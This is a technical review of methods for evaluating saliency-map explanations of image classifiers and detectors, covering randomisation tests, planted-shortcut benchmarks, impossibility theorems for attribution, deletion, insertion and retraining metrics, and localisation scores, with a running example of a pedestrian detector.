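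$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's scores, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the possible values. A positive $q$ means that the map for the random network has higher entropy than the original.

Under the complexity version, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient methods that had outperformed it in 2018. All the methods changed to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no test. No method was consistently best, and a map of random scores, which should rank last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the repaired versions between 0.53 and 0.74, a small improvement.

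*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original top-down randomisation test to its own maps and concludes from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity can't support that conclusion, given what Binder and colleagues showed about noise. A team can still use the test to reject a method whose maps never change, provided the team keeps the signs of the scores, randomises the whole network and includes images with more than one object.

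### Planting a shortcut

Planted-cause tests are closer to what a developer needs, which is to know whether an explanation would reveal a particular kind of fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays but isn't told that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

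They created such models by adding an artificial signal to all the training images of one class. For hand X-rays, where the model had to estimate bone age, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the images of children before puberty. Their other signals were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

Adding a signal doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so they checked whether it did. They took untagged images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and measured what percentage switched to the tagged class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. They then tested four attribution methods, one concept method (TCAV) and one method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

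| Question | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation reveal a shortcut the user already suspects? | For attribution, the shortcut model's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that marks only the tag | Attribution and concept methods found the tag and the stripes but did worse with the blur |
| Would it alert a user who suspects nothing? | Explanations from shortcut and clean models for untagged images | No method did so conclusively |
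| Does it accuse clean models? | Explanations from clean and shortcut models for tagged images | Attribution methods were prone to false alarms |

Saliency maps' poor result on untagged images is partly unavoidable, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The woman on the zebra crossing is an easier case because the stripes are in the picture, although if a map highlights them, the developer may still blame the map.

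Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They saw either explanations from SmoothGrad (an average of gradient maps over noisy copies of the image), TCAV or the training-image method, or only the model's predictions. Some were warned about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, none of the methods helped people detect the shortcut. With it, only TCAV did, and only for visible signals. A method that helps only once somebody has guessed the fault can confirm a suspicion, but it can't serve as a general search for unknown faults.

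*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation. Contrary to the general verdict, it argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Both claims could be true, because a program may find a statistical difference between explanations that an engineer with only one model would never notice. That difference might be enough for an automated monitor, but a developer reading explanation maps needs a visible one.

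### Synthetic images and newer tests

FunnyBirds is a benchmark of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and feet. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, which leaves no hole in the image, then measure how much the classifier's score changes and compare this with the importance that the explanation assigned to the beak. Removing parts shows which ones the classifier uses, so researchers don't need to plant a shortcut for it to learn. The benchmark only tests whole parts, so it can't show whether a map is right about individual pixels. Its clean images of birds are also very different from images of a rainy street.

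It is still in use. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) included it when evaluating a method that combines saliency maps with named concepts, and reports that the method consistently beat existing ones across the evaluation. The method's developers ran the comparison, as is usual in this field.

Newer planted tests better control how strong the shortcut is and whether the model learned it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto small photographs and adds a coloured patch, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases, where chance would be 10%, so testers can see whether a method works only when the shortcut is nearly perfect. A separate test set with randomly assigned cues shows how much accuracy the model loses without the shortcut.

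*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) checks whether a model learned the planted sound before scoring the explanation. The model counts as having learned it only if it does significantly better on recordings that contain the sound than on recordings that don't. Otherwise, the paper scores the explanation as it would for a clean model, so a method doesn't lose points for failing to report something the model never used.

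Test data can also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of images with questions about them, gives the example of an explanation that highlights the words "left of". The explanation may be faithful, or the model may have found the answer another way and the explanation may be wrong. *GridVQA-X* therefore checks whether simpler cues, such as an object's colour, predict the answer better than chance, and its design removes most such cues.

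### How many flags are false alarms

Suppose a team trains 20 pedestrian detectors to rely on crossings and 20 not to, then gives their saliency maps to auditors who don't know which is which. The auditors flag 18 of the detectors with this shortcut and 6 of those without it. They have found 90% of the faulty detectors but also wrongly flagged 30% of the clean ones.

Now the same auditors examine real models, and 10% of these have such a shortcut. Among 1,000 models, they would flag 90 of the 100 with the shortcut and 270 of the 900 without it. Only a quarter of the flagged models have the fault:

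$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.36} = 25\%$$

Only 10 of the 640 unflagged models have the shortcut, so a clear result is still useful. It lowers the probability that a model has the shortcut from 10% to about 1.6%. But a team that retrained every flagged model would waste three quarters of its effort. If the auditors wrongly flagged only 1 in 10 clean models, half of the flagged models would have the shortcut. This share also depends on the assumption that 10% of all real models have the shortcut. If half of them did, 75% of the models flagged in the original audit would have it.

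Twenty clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. The usual 95% interval around 6 out of 20 runs from 12% to 54%, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 16% to 46%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, a team would need at least 29 clean models and no false alarms, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. Training 29 full-size detectors is expensive, so a team might use smaller ones, but it would then have to argue that the result also holds for full-size detectors.

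### Are planted shortcuts too easy?

The main objection to all of these tests is that a planted cause may be much simpler than a natural one. A tag sits in one place and looks the same every time, while a real detector might rely slightly on each of several cues, such as stripes, upright shapes and the time of day. Adebayo and colleagues' 85% threshold strengthens this objection because it selects models that depend almost completely on the shortcut.

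Some natural shortcuts are as crude as the ones planted in these tests. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Their own tests used real X-rays with a kind of tag that hospitals put on images, as well as a blurred background, which is much harder to see than a tag. Testers can make a planted shortcut more realistic by lowering its correlation with the label or by combining several cues.

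The objection also weakens successes more than failures. A method that finds a bright tag may still miss a subtle combination of cues, so success on planted shortcuts is weak evidence that it will find natural ones. But if it misses the tag, it is unlikely to do better when the cause is harder to see. There may be exceptions, such as a method designed for diffuse cues like lighting. Adebayo and colleagues also mention research on text that found success depended on the task and the type of shortcut. For the pedestrian detector, it would make sense to plant several different shortcuts and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

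### What attributions cannot tell us

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output $f(x)$ and its average output over a baseline of one or more comparison inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

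The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves slightly away from its current value, and who looks only at the attributions. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in question near $x$ with simple piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

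Suppose the user must decide whether small changes to the feature affect the output. Let $\mathrm{Spec}$ be her guaranteed chance of being right about any model in which they don't, and $\mathrm{Sens}$ her guaranteed chance for any model in which they do. Then, whatever rule she uses to interpret the attributions,

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

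A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the contrast of the crossing's stripes, with a value of 0.8 in the current frame and a baseline of 0.2 for faded paint. Because it is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at $f(0.8) - f(0.2)$.

| Model | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.8 | Score between 0.7 and 0.9 | Attribution | Do small changes matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
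| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | Constant at 0.7 | 0 | No |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | Constant at 0.7 | 0.4 | No |

Models A and B get the same attribution although they behave differently near 0.8, and A and C get different attributions although they behave identically there. Each attribution correctly measures the effect of the current stripes compared with faded ones, but the user asked about small changes to the current stripes.

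This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce the models it depends on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, and a single pixel rarely matters much to a classifier. Their results may apply less to whole regions such as a crossing, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

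*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the "Rashomon property", roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. The paper includes a version that a computer has checked line by line, so a mistake in the logic is very unlikely, but engineers still have to decide whether the assumptions fit their detector. They probably do in the running example, because pedestrians and stripes nearly always appeared together in training, and two equally accurate detectors could rely on them to different degrees.

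Neither result rules out learning how a model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues note that common attribution methods do describe linear models correctly, and they prove that the gradient answers the question reliably for sufficiently small changes. They also prove that a user can simply query the model. Suppose that its output can change by at most $L$ times the change in a feature, and that the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries she never accuses an unaffected model, and she detects an affected one with a probability of at least

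$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. With ten features that can vary together, it takes about 20,000. That would take less than five minutes at the speed D-RISE ran YOLOv3, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and a crossing covers thousands of pixels.

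The developer can avoid this by testing the stripes as a whole. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, begins with a check that doesn't require editing the input. It selects texts that contain a suspicious cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue suggests, and tests whether the model predicts the cue's label more often than it does for texts without the cue. Similarly, the developer could collect frames of empty crossings and frames of empty road, and compare how often the detector falsely reports a pedestrian. If the crossings produce more false detections, she can paint out the stripes in frames with real pedestrians and see whether the scores fall. This second test takes two runs per frame, or 1,000 runs for 500 frames. Its result may depend on what she paints in place of the stripes.

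## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the image

Painting out the stripes and rerunning the detector is a small removal test. Researchers extend this to whole saliency maps by hiding the highest-ranked pixels a few percent at a time, rerunning the detector at each step, and combining the results into a single score. The test needs no specially trained model, so a team can run it on the detector it intends to use on the road. But each removed pixel has to be replaced with some value, and the choice of value can determine which explanation method scores best.

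### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two standard versions, deletion and insertion, in the same paper as RISE. Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their score on the saliency map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 5%, with a replacement value such as grey. Run the model again and record its confidence in the original output.
3. Replace the next 5%, and continue until nothing of the image remains.
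4. Plot the confidence against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

If the confidences are $c_0, \dots, c_K$ at the shares $t_0 = 0, \dots, t_K = 1$, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{c_{k-1} + c_k}{2}\,(t_k - t_{k-1})$$

A small area means that the confidence fell quickly, so the map probably gave high ranks to pixels the model needed. Insertion starts from an image filled with the replacement value and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. If both tests use the same replacement value, restoring the top quarter of the pixels gives the same image as deleting the bottom three quarters. Insertion therefore produces the same images as deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first, but in reverse order.

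A detector outputs boxes as well as class probabilities, so to evaluate D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues measured how similar the detector's output stayed to the original detection. The step size matters more here than for a classifier. If the woman on the crossing covers 3% of the frame, a first step of 5% may remove all of her, in which case a map that ranks her head first will score the same as one that ranks her shoes first. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that studies typically go through all the pixels, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

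### A ranking that reverses

Suppose methods A and B have each produced a map for the woman, and an engineer runs the deletion test twice, once replacing the removed parts of the image with grey and once blurring them. The confidence values in this example are invented.

| Method and replacement | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grey | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
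| B, grey | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| A, blur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| B, blur | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.425 |

With equal steps, the two end values count half, so A's area with grey is $0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.30$. A looks more faithful with grey and B with blur, although the maps and the detector are the same in both tests.

This could happen if A's map were a scatter of fine specks and B's map were one compact area. Covering the woman in grey specks makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so the detector's confidence drops at once. Blurring the specks instead has very little effect, because the detector can fill in a few missing pixels from their surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that blurring small regions has little effect on a good classifier, so they used a constant value for deletion. For insertion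 they used blur, because an oval region on a plain canvas might look like a balloon to the classifier. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, which is questionable for a faithfulness test because an odd-looking image can fool a classifier without losing any of the information it needs.

### Lost information or a strange image

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They took ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on images altered this way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there,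 but the original network could not use it because it had never seen such images.

Confidence can therefore fall because the pixels highlighted by the map were important, or merely because the altered image looks strange. If the strangeness causes most of the fall, removing pixels in any order will lower confidence quickly, and a useless map can get a good score.

The choice of replacement value can also favour particular methods. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and varied only the replacement value. Their 11 options included zero, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the option used. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so this stability may reflect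 how quickly a map brings the image back to something the network recognises.

They show that the problem arises even in a linear model, the simplest case. Suppose a score is 0.4 times the brightness of the stripes plus 1.0 times the brightness of the woman's coat. The stripes have a brightness of 0.9 and the coat 0.2, so setting the stripes to zero lowers the score by 0.36 and setting the coat to zero lowers it by 0.20. A map must therefore rank the stripes first to get the best deletion score. If the replacement only darkens each region by 0.1, the score drops by 0.04 for the stripes and 0.10 for the coat, so the best map ranks the coat first. Gradient × input gives the first ranking and the plain gradient gives the second, though both describe the model correctly.

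For linear models, Picard and colleagues prove that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, which covers one region at a time, score best when removed features are replaced with zero. For added random noise, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The proof for noise has a sign error. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature on average, and disturbing the feature with the largest weight first would raise the model's output. The result holds for noise that lowers the features on average, and in either case the best order depends only on the weights. A masking method may therefore do especially well when the test hides pixels the same way the method did. An engineer comparing D-RISE with a gradient method should include a replacement value that D-RISE did not use.

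Filling the gap with a realistic generated background does not always solve this, as an example from Picard and colleagues shows. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model used to replace the snow will probably produce more snow. The same could happen with a detector that relies on crossings. If half a crossing were still visible, the generator would complete the stripes, the detector's confidence would stay high, and a faithful map would get a bad score.

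Picard and colleagues found that the standard replacement values that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose computing an image that sets the activations just before a model's last layer to zero. In their tests, this gave a better balance between removing information and avoiding strange images. However, the image has to be computed separately for every model, and they acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best one.

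### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they compute maps for all the training and test images, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Retraining means that the grey patches are no longer unfamiliar input, because similar patches appear in both the training and test images.

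They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. When they removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, the original model still degraded quickly. The retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

On photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random. The experiment covered 18 methods and required 2,700 training runs, five on each of 540 altered datasets. Few teams could do that many runs with a full-size detector.

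ROAR also evaluates a different model from the one the team wants to explain, which is a serious problem when looking for shortcuts. Suppose a faithful map shows that the detector relies on stripes. ROAR removes the stripes from the training images, and a new detector trained on those images learns to recognise people by their outlines instead. Its accuracy barely falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone, and they test several removal levels so that a late drop shows up. These tests can reveal redundancy in the data, but they don't show which of the redundant features the original detector uses.

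### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that retraining has another fault, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. For example, a network may have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test replaces it with grey. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

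One test of how much this matters was to train a network on the shapes alone, without any pixel values. With shapes from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative is ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes the gaps harder to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

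$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to spot the averages.

Rong and colleagues tested ROAD by ranking eight explanation methods twice, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and did not retrain the model, the two rankings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.58. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary. Without it, scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

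A correlation of 0.58 still leaves plenty of disagreement. All eight methods were also variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop, so the test gives little evidence of how ROAD would rank D-RISE against Grad-CAM. Filling a large gap, such as one covering the whole woman, would produce a smooth smear, which might be as unlike a detector's training images as a grey patch.

ROAR and ROAD also tend to give better scores to blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed existing maps with a Gaussian filter, without using the model or the image. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. An earlier result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* (2021) had suggested the same effect. Smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two methods whose maps were already smoother.

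Song and colleagues argue from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, that smoothing a map can't add information about the model. The better scores could still be right, because smoothing a noisy measurement can make it more accurate without adding information. Their comparison of two random rankings, neither of which contains any information about the model, is more convincing. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it with only 28%. This result also raises a doubt about the two winners in the ROAR study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

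### Attention masking and the breast MRI study

With transformers, researchers can remove parts of an image without filling in replacement values. These networks divide an image into patches and use attention weights to control how much each patch draws on the others. Attention masking excludes the chosen patches from this calculation.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three fixed replacement values. Their model classified MRI scans of single breasts as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split 1,022 scans into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, with no patient in more than one group. They evaluated seven saliency methods, removing 5% of the patches at a time. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better, for a random ranking and the two strongest methods. Gradient Attention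 Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from all the layers.

| Removal | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches were replaced with black, Grad-CAM scored only 0.008 better than a random ranking, and the 95% intervals overlapped (0.338 to 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.348 to 0.363 for random). With attention masking, the difference was 0.176 and the intervals were far apart. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two methods, but the random ranking's score changed a great deal, which suggests that black patches lowered the model's confidence wherever they were.

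Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, but masking with the darkest value in each scan worked nearly as well, with a difference of 0.153. Masking with "black" failed, probably in part because they set it to an extreme value far below anything in the test scans. The darkest-value result is encouraging for detectors without attention layers, such as YOLOv3, though dark areas are normal in an MRI scan, unlike a black patch in a daylight street scene.

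The paper also concludes that rankings depend strongly on the removal strategy. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, which swap places by at most 0.01 and always with overlapping intervals. Among the weaker methods, the paper gives two different areas for GMAR-L1 with attention masking, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another. The lower value may be a copying error, because it and its interval exactly match those of a neighbouring method. Whether or not it is, the order of the weaker methods is uncertain.

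HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with attention masking, scoring only 0.417, even though it avoids the single weight per feature map that made Grad-CAM highlight an unused part of the image. Grad-CAM's maps were more diffuse in the malignant example shown, so blurriness may have raised its score here too, although nobody has tested that for attention masking.

Grad-CAM produces class-specific maps, which explain one chosen class such as "malignant", while maps of raw attention weights are class-agnostic, or the same for every class. Deletion measures the confidence in one class, which gives class-specific methods an advantage. Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for attention in the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's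 lead had therefore come from using maps specific to the class being measured.

These results come from one model with an accuracy of 0.57, which found only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect what a model does however well it performs. This is right by definition, but they also say it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for stronger models. The collapse of the black-patch test is probably safer to generalise than the ranking, since Hooker and colleagues saw the same kind of effect in a much more accurate classifier.

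### Metrics that disagree with one another

Different metrics can rank explanation methods differently, even on the same images. XRAI scores whole regions, and DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference image. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), XRAI beat DeepLIFT on ImageNet insertion (0.40 to 0.28) but lost on deletion, where lower is better (0.086 to 0.014). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this happens because sharp maps do well on deletion, whereas insertion favors spread-out maps, which restore more of the secondary evidence early. The paper favors deletion because it starts from the real image, and insertion starts from an artificial one.

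Tomsett and colleagues (2020) examined whether removal tests without retraining give consistent results and, according to Rong and colleagues, found "an alarmingly low agreement". A developer who reads that a method is "the most faithful" should therefore check which metric was used and whether other metrics give the same result.

Some metrics measure different properties. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so a map that gives the stripes nearly all the importance can score the same as one that spreads it almost evenly. Faithfulness correlation uses the scores themselves. It removes many sets of regions, adds up the map's scores for each set, and checks whether removing sets with higher totals changes the output more. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write ten such metrics in a common notation and prove that a single map can be optimal on all of them.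 If this were generally true, the disagreements would only show that existing methods fall short of the optimum.

But the proof assumes that a map exists whose totals rank every set of regions correctly, and for many models no such map can exist. Suppose the detector needs either the woman's head or her legs. Removing one of them changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 0.8. Removing the parked van lowers it by 0.1, whether or not her head is visible. Removing the van alone lowers the score more than removing the legs alone, so the map must give the van a higher importance than the legs. "Head and van" then has a higher total than "head and legs", although removing the head and legs lowers the score eight times as much. No assignment of one number per region can avoid this, so the metrics have to reward different compromises. Guo and colleagues also used all ten metrics to select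 the explanations they trained their own method on, so its high scores on those metrics are weak evidence of faithfulness.

### A protocol for comparing methods

A team can still learn something from removal tests if it decides the details before seeing any results. For the pedestrian detector, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. **Fix the replacement values in advance.** Use at least three of different kinds, such as the average colour, a strong blur and ROAD's neighbour averages, and add attention masking if the detector is a transformer. Fix the step size and the stopping point too. Steps should be small compared with the pedestrians.
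2. **Include random rankings.** One should remove scattered pixels and another should remove blocks about as compact as the regions on the maps. If a random ranking lowers the confidence as fast as every method does, that replacement value can't distinguish between them.
3. **Compare like with like.** Rank class-specific methods only against each other, and do the same for class-agnostic ones.
4. **Report an interval for each difference.** Compute A's area minus B's area for every frame, and give a 95% interval for the average.
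5. **Require agreement.** Call A more faithful than B only if the interval excludes zero in the same direction for every replacement value.

Some explanation methods score worse than random rankings. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), both gradient × input and occlusion scored below random on insertion for three of four ImageNet models. Without the random row, the table would have shown only that they scored lower than other methods.

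When two explanation methods are tested on the same frames, an interval for the difference between their scores is better than a separate interval for each method, because some frames are hard for every method and this variation cancels out in the difference. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) reports intervals for differences on 1,000 photographs. It computes them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the results many times and recording how much the average varies, and it marks a comparison as inconclusive if the interval includes zero. Consecutive frames from a car are almost identical, so teams evaluating driving systems should resample whole drives instead of single frames, or the interval will be too narrow.

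The last rule will often leave the team without a winner. In the example with grey and blur, averaging the two areas would put B slightly ahead, at 0.40 against about 0.41, but would hide that each method clearly won one test. Reporting the reversal is more useful. Sarpong and Commey similarly ask for attributions to be reported with the assumptions behind them, and the replacement value is one of these.

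The test takes a modest amount of computing time. With 500 frames, three replacement values, 20 steps, two methods and two random rankings, the detector processes 120,000 images. At the speed D-RISE ran YOLOv3, that takes about 28 minutes, not counting the time to compute the maps.

The developer's own test of the stripes also needs a control. She should paint over an equally large patch of plain road at a similar distance from the pedestrian, using the same replacement values. If the detector's score falls by 0.30 when she paints over the stripes and by 0.25 when she paints over the plain patch, the painting itself probably causes most of the fall. If painting over the plain patch lowers the score by only 0.02, she has good evidence that the detector relies on the stripes, whatever the saliency map highlighted.

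## Checking overlap with objects, stability and agreement between methods

Developers often defend a saliency map with three checks that are simpler than a removal test but don't establish that the map reflects how the detector works. They check that its red area covers the pedestrian, that it hardly changes between similar frames, and that a second method produces much the same map. A program that ignored the detector and painted a red blob at the centre of every box would do well on all three, because the blob would cover most pedestrians, move only when the box moved, and agree with any other method that favours the middle of the box. The checks are still worth running, as long as testers compare the map's results with those of an uninformative baseline such as the blob.

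### Overlap with the annotated object

Localisation, the overlap between a map and the annotated object, has two common scores. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its single highest pixel lies on the object, and the result is the share of hits. The energy score uses the whole map. It adds up the importance $L_{ij}$ of the pixels inside the object's box and divides by the total for the image:

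$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

If the values inside the woman's box add up to 30 and the values elsewhere to 70, the energy score is 30%.

Suppose a method scores 95 hits on 100 pedestrians, measured against their outlines, and the rule "always point at the centre of the box" scores 90. The method improves on the rule by only 5 of a possible 10 hits, and even that gain may be luck. If the two differ on just five pedestrians and the method wins all five, the result is as one-sided as five tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way, which happens once in 16 tries on average. The rule would score 100 if hits were measured against boxes instead of outlines, because the centre of a box is always inside it.

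The choice of target also affects the scores of real methods. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE scored 97% against boxes but 85% against outlines for YOLOv3's detections in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The obvious baseline for the energy score is a map with the same value everywhere. Its score equals the box's share of the image, perhaps 3% for a distant woman and 40% for a bus close to the camera.

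Even a score well above the baseline is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the measure assumes that the detector uses only the object and not its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues, who acknowledge this problem, trained YOLOv3 on photographs with a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box. On photographs without dots, its average precision for hydrants fell by about 11%, so it had come to rely partly on the dot. When they moved the dot to an empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map correctly pointed to the dot. But in the training images, the dot sat on a corner of the box, which usually isn't part of the hydrant, so a faithful map that peaked there would count as a miss against the hydrant's outline. A team that chose its explanation method by overlap would likewise tend to reject the one that revealed the stripes.

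In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues classify overlap with annotated boxes as a measure of "persuasibility", or how well people understand and agree with an explanation. They measure fidelity separately. This classification is right, because high overlap shows that a map is plausible and that it concerns the object the engineer asked about, not someone nearby.

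### Better overlap without better faithfulness

Some researchers train models to produce better maps and then report the overlap as proof of success. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested one such method on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a classifier to name the type of brain tumour, once in the usual way and once with an extra reward for consistent Grad-CAM maps. If the software flipped a slice, for example, the map was supposed to flip too. Neither version used the tumour outlines in training.

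| | Usual training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Energy inside the tumour outline | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap scores rose, but one removal score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences in insertion and deletion scores were also smaller than the variation between the five groups of test patients. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap should not count as better faithfulness, and their results support this. But the results don't show that faithfulness stayed the same, because the two kinds of training produced different models, and a deletion area depends on how easily a model loses confidence as well as on the map. Comparing each model's map with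 a random ranking would have helped to separate these effects.

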